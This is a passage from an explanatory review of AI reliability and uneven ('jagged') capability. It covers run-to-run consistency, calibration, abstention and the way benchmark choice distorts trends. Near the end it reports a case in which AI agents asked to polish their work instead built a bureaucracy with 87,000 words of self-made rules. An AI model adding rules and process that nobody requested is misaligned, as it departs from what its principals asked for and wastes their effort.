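Models became much more accurate over the period, but this consistency score remained low for all of them. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

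A low consistency score doesn't necessarily make a model less useful. Suppose an old model always completes four tasks out of ten and always fails the other six. It is 40% accurate and perfectly consistent. A new model always completes six and completes each of the other four in three runs out of five. It is 84% accurate, but its consistency is only 0.62. Most people would prefer the new model, but they would find it harder to predict which attempts will fail, because it can fail a task in one run and complete it in the next.

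Results on robustness were mixed. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed details such as the format of dates. Most models handled both well. Many still did worse when the instructions were reworded, although the newest models were somewhat better. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing single questions had only small effects. Agents may be more sensitive because a different reading of the instructions at the start of a long task can affect every later step.

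The agents also rated their own confidence after each attempt. Recent models were clearly better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a user who wants to know which answers to check needs ratings that separate successes from failures, and the ratings did not consistently get better at this. AUROC, which measures this separation, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse for some of the newest models.

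*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, whose author also worked on the reliability study, describes a related test in which GPT-5.4 was underconfident, rather than overconfident as models usually are. The model could report 25% confidence when its real chance of success was 75%. A user who knew this could adjust for it, as long as the model was still more confident in its better answers.

Overall, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Faulty tests can make models look less predictable than they are. When the team removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, calibration improved for nearly all models, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

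Some measures of whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly have got worse. One benchmark takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-5.4 has a higher rate than GPT-5.2. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a newer model can have a higher rate while making fewer mistakes overall.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as a share of wrong and declined |
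|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Newer model | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The newer model makes 12 mistakes instead of 20, but when it doesn't know the answer it is less likely to decline.

### Tests that are too easy and tests chosen to be hard

The choice of tests can distort all these trends. Saturated tests make models look more even than they are, and stricter scoring can reveal hidden differences. With partial credit on the business cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 81.6%, a range of less than 7 points. When Patel and colleagues gave credit only to answers that met every requirement, the scores fell to 49.6%, 47.6% and 32.0%, a range of almost 18 points. The differences between business disciplines also grew.

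Other tests make models look more uneven, because people write or choose them to expose failures. ARC's designers, for example, released a harder version when models mastered the first, and then a third that was harder still. Anyone who looks only at the newest version will find models doing badly, even if they have improved on every earlier one.

Selecting questions that models fail can also create an illusion of progress. Suppose a model answers each easy question correctly 95% of the time, with random errors. A tester asks it 1,000 of these questions and keeps the 50 or so that it gets wrong. The model has scored zero on this set, but if it tries the same questions again, it will get about 95% of them right. A later model that is no better would therefore appear to have improved enormously. To avoid this, the tester has to rerun the old model on the selected questions and compare the new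 model's score with the old model's second score.

*On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay on how people judge AI, argues that the gap between models' best and worst performance is growing, because the best results keep improving while every model so far still makes basic mistakes on some tasks. It gives no measurements, and the worst result depends heavily on how many tasks people try. If a model fails at 1% of all kinds of task, someone who tries ten kinds has about a 10% chance of finding a failure. If people between them try 500 kinds, the chance is over 99%. A model could therefore improve greatly and still make a basic mistake that gets widely shared.

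To measure the trend fairly, researchers would need to choose a broad set of tasks before seeing any model's results, including some hard enough to leave room for improvement. They would then give the same tasks to old models, new models and a group of people. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' nine tests meet some of these conditions, but they lack human scores and most are now too easy.

### Will the unevenness last?

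Mollick predicted in December 2025 that jaggedness would remain a large part of AI. His main example was models' lack of lasting memory, which may be harder to fix than researchers expect. In the same post, he describes Tomas Pueyo's opposing view that even the weakest abilities of AI will eventually exceed people's, because AI is improving quickly while human ability is mostly fixed. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to persist but allow that it may be temporary.

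Pueyo's argument holds even if the spread doesn't narrow. If a model is 4 standard deviations above the human average at one task and 1 below it at another, and both rise by 3, the gap between them is still 5, but the model is now better than the average person at both. *On Jaggedness* concludes from this that by the time a very uneven model's worst ability matches people's, its other abilities will be far beyond theirs. Someone who judges AI only by its worst mistakes will therefore notice late how capable it has become.

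Mollick's more recent account suggests that the kind of weakness has changed. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he thinks Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. The model still falls well behind people in places, mostly in taste and judgement, but he writes that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

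In one test, Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was a dull fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model also explained the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it didn't notice any of them itself.

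In another test, the model designed and wrote a study of what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes a third case. Mollick had a team of AI agents building three-dimensional worlds, and they made 328 in two days. He then told them to stop building new ones and polish those they had. A few days later, he found that they had set up a bureaucracy to do this, with 87,000 words of rules.

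These are Mollick's impressions alone, based on tasks he chose himself, and he had early access to the model. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it. Mollick is unsure whether some of the failures came from the model's poor taste or from his own vague instructions. A person given the same one-line request might have misunderstood it too, but nobody has tested this.

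Simple errors have not disappeared either. Astra failed 7.6% of the families of easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, which came out the same month and selects for failures. The two accounts are compatible if simple errors are now so rare that a user can complete several large projects without noticing any.

Poor judgement is harder to measure than a miscounted letter because there is no answer key. Patel and colleagues' marking scheme gives credit for each required point in an answer, so a paper that is far too long could still score well. Models' benchmark scores could therefore become more even while this kind of weakness remained. Users may still be able to foresee it. The 182-page paper and the 87,000 words of rules both came from a model that kept writing for too long, and a user who has seen this once can set a limit on length or effort next time.
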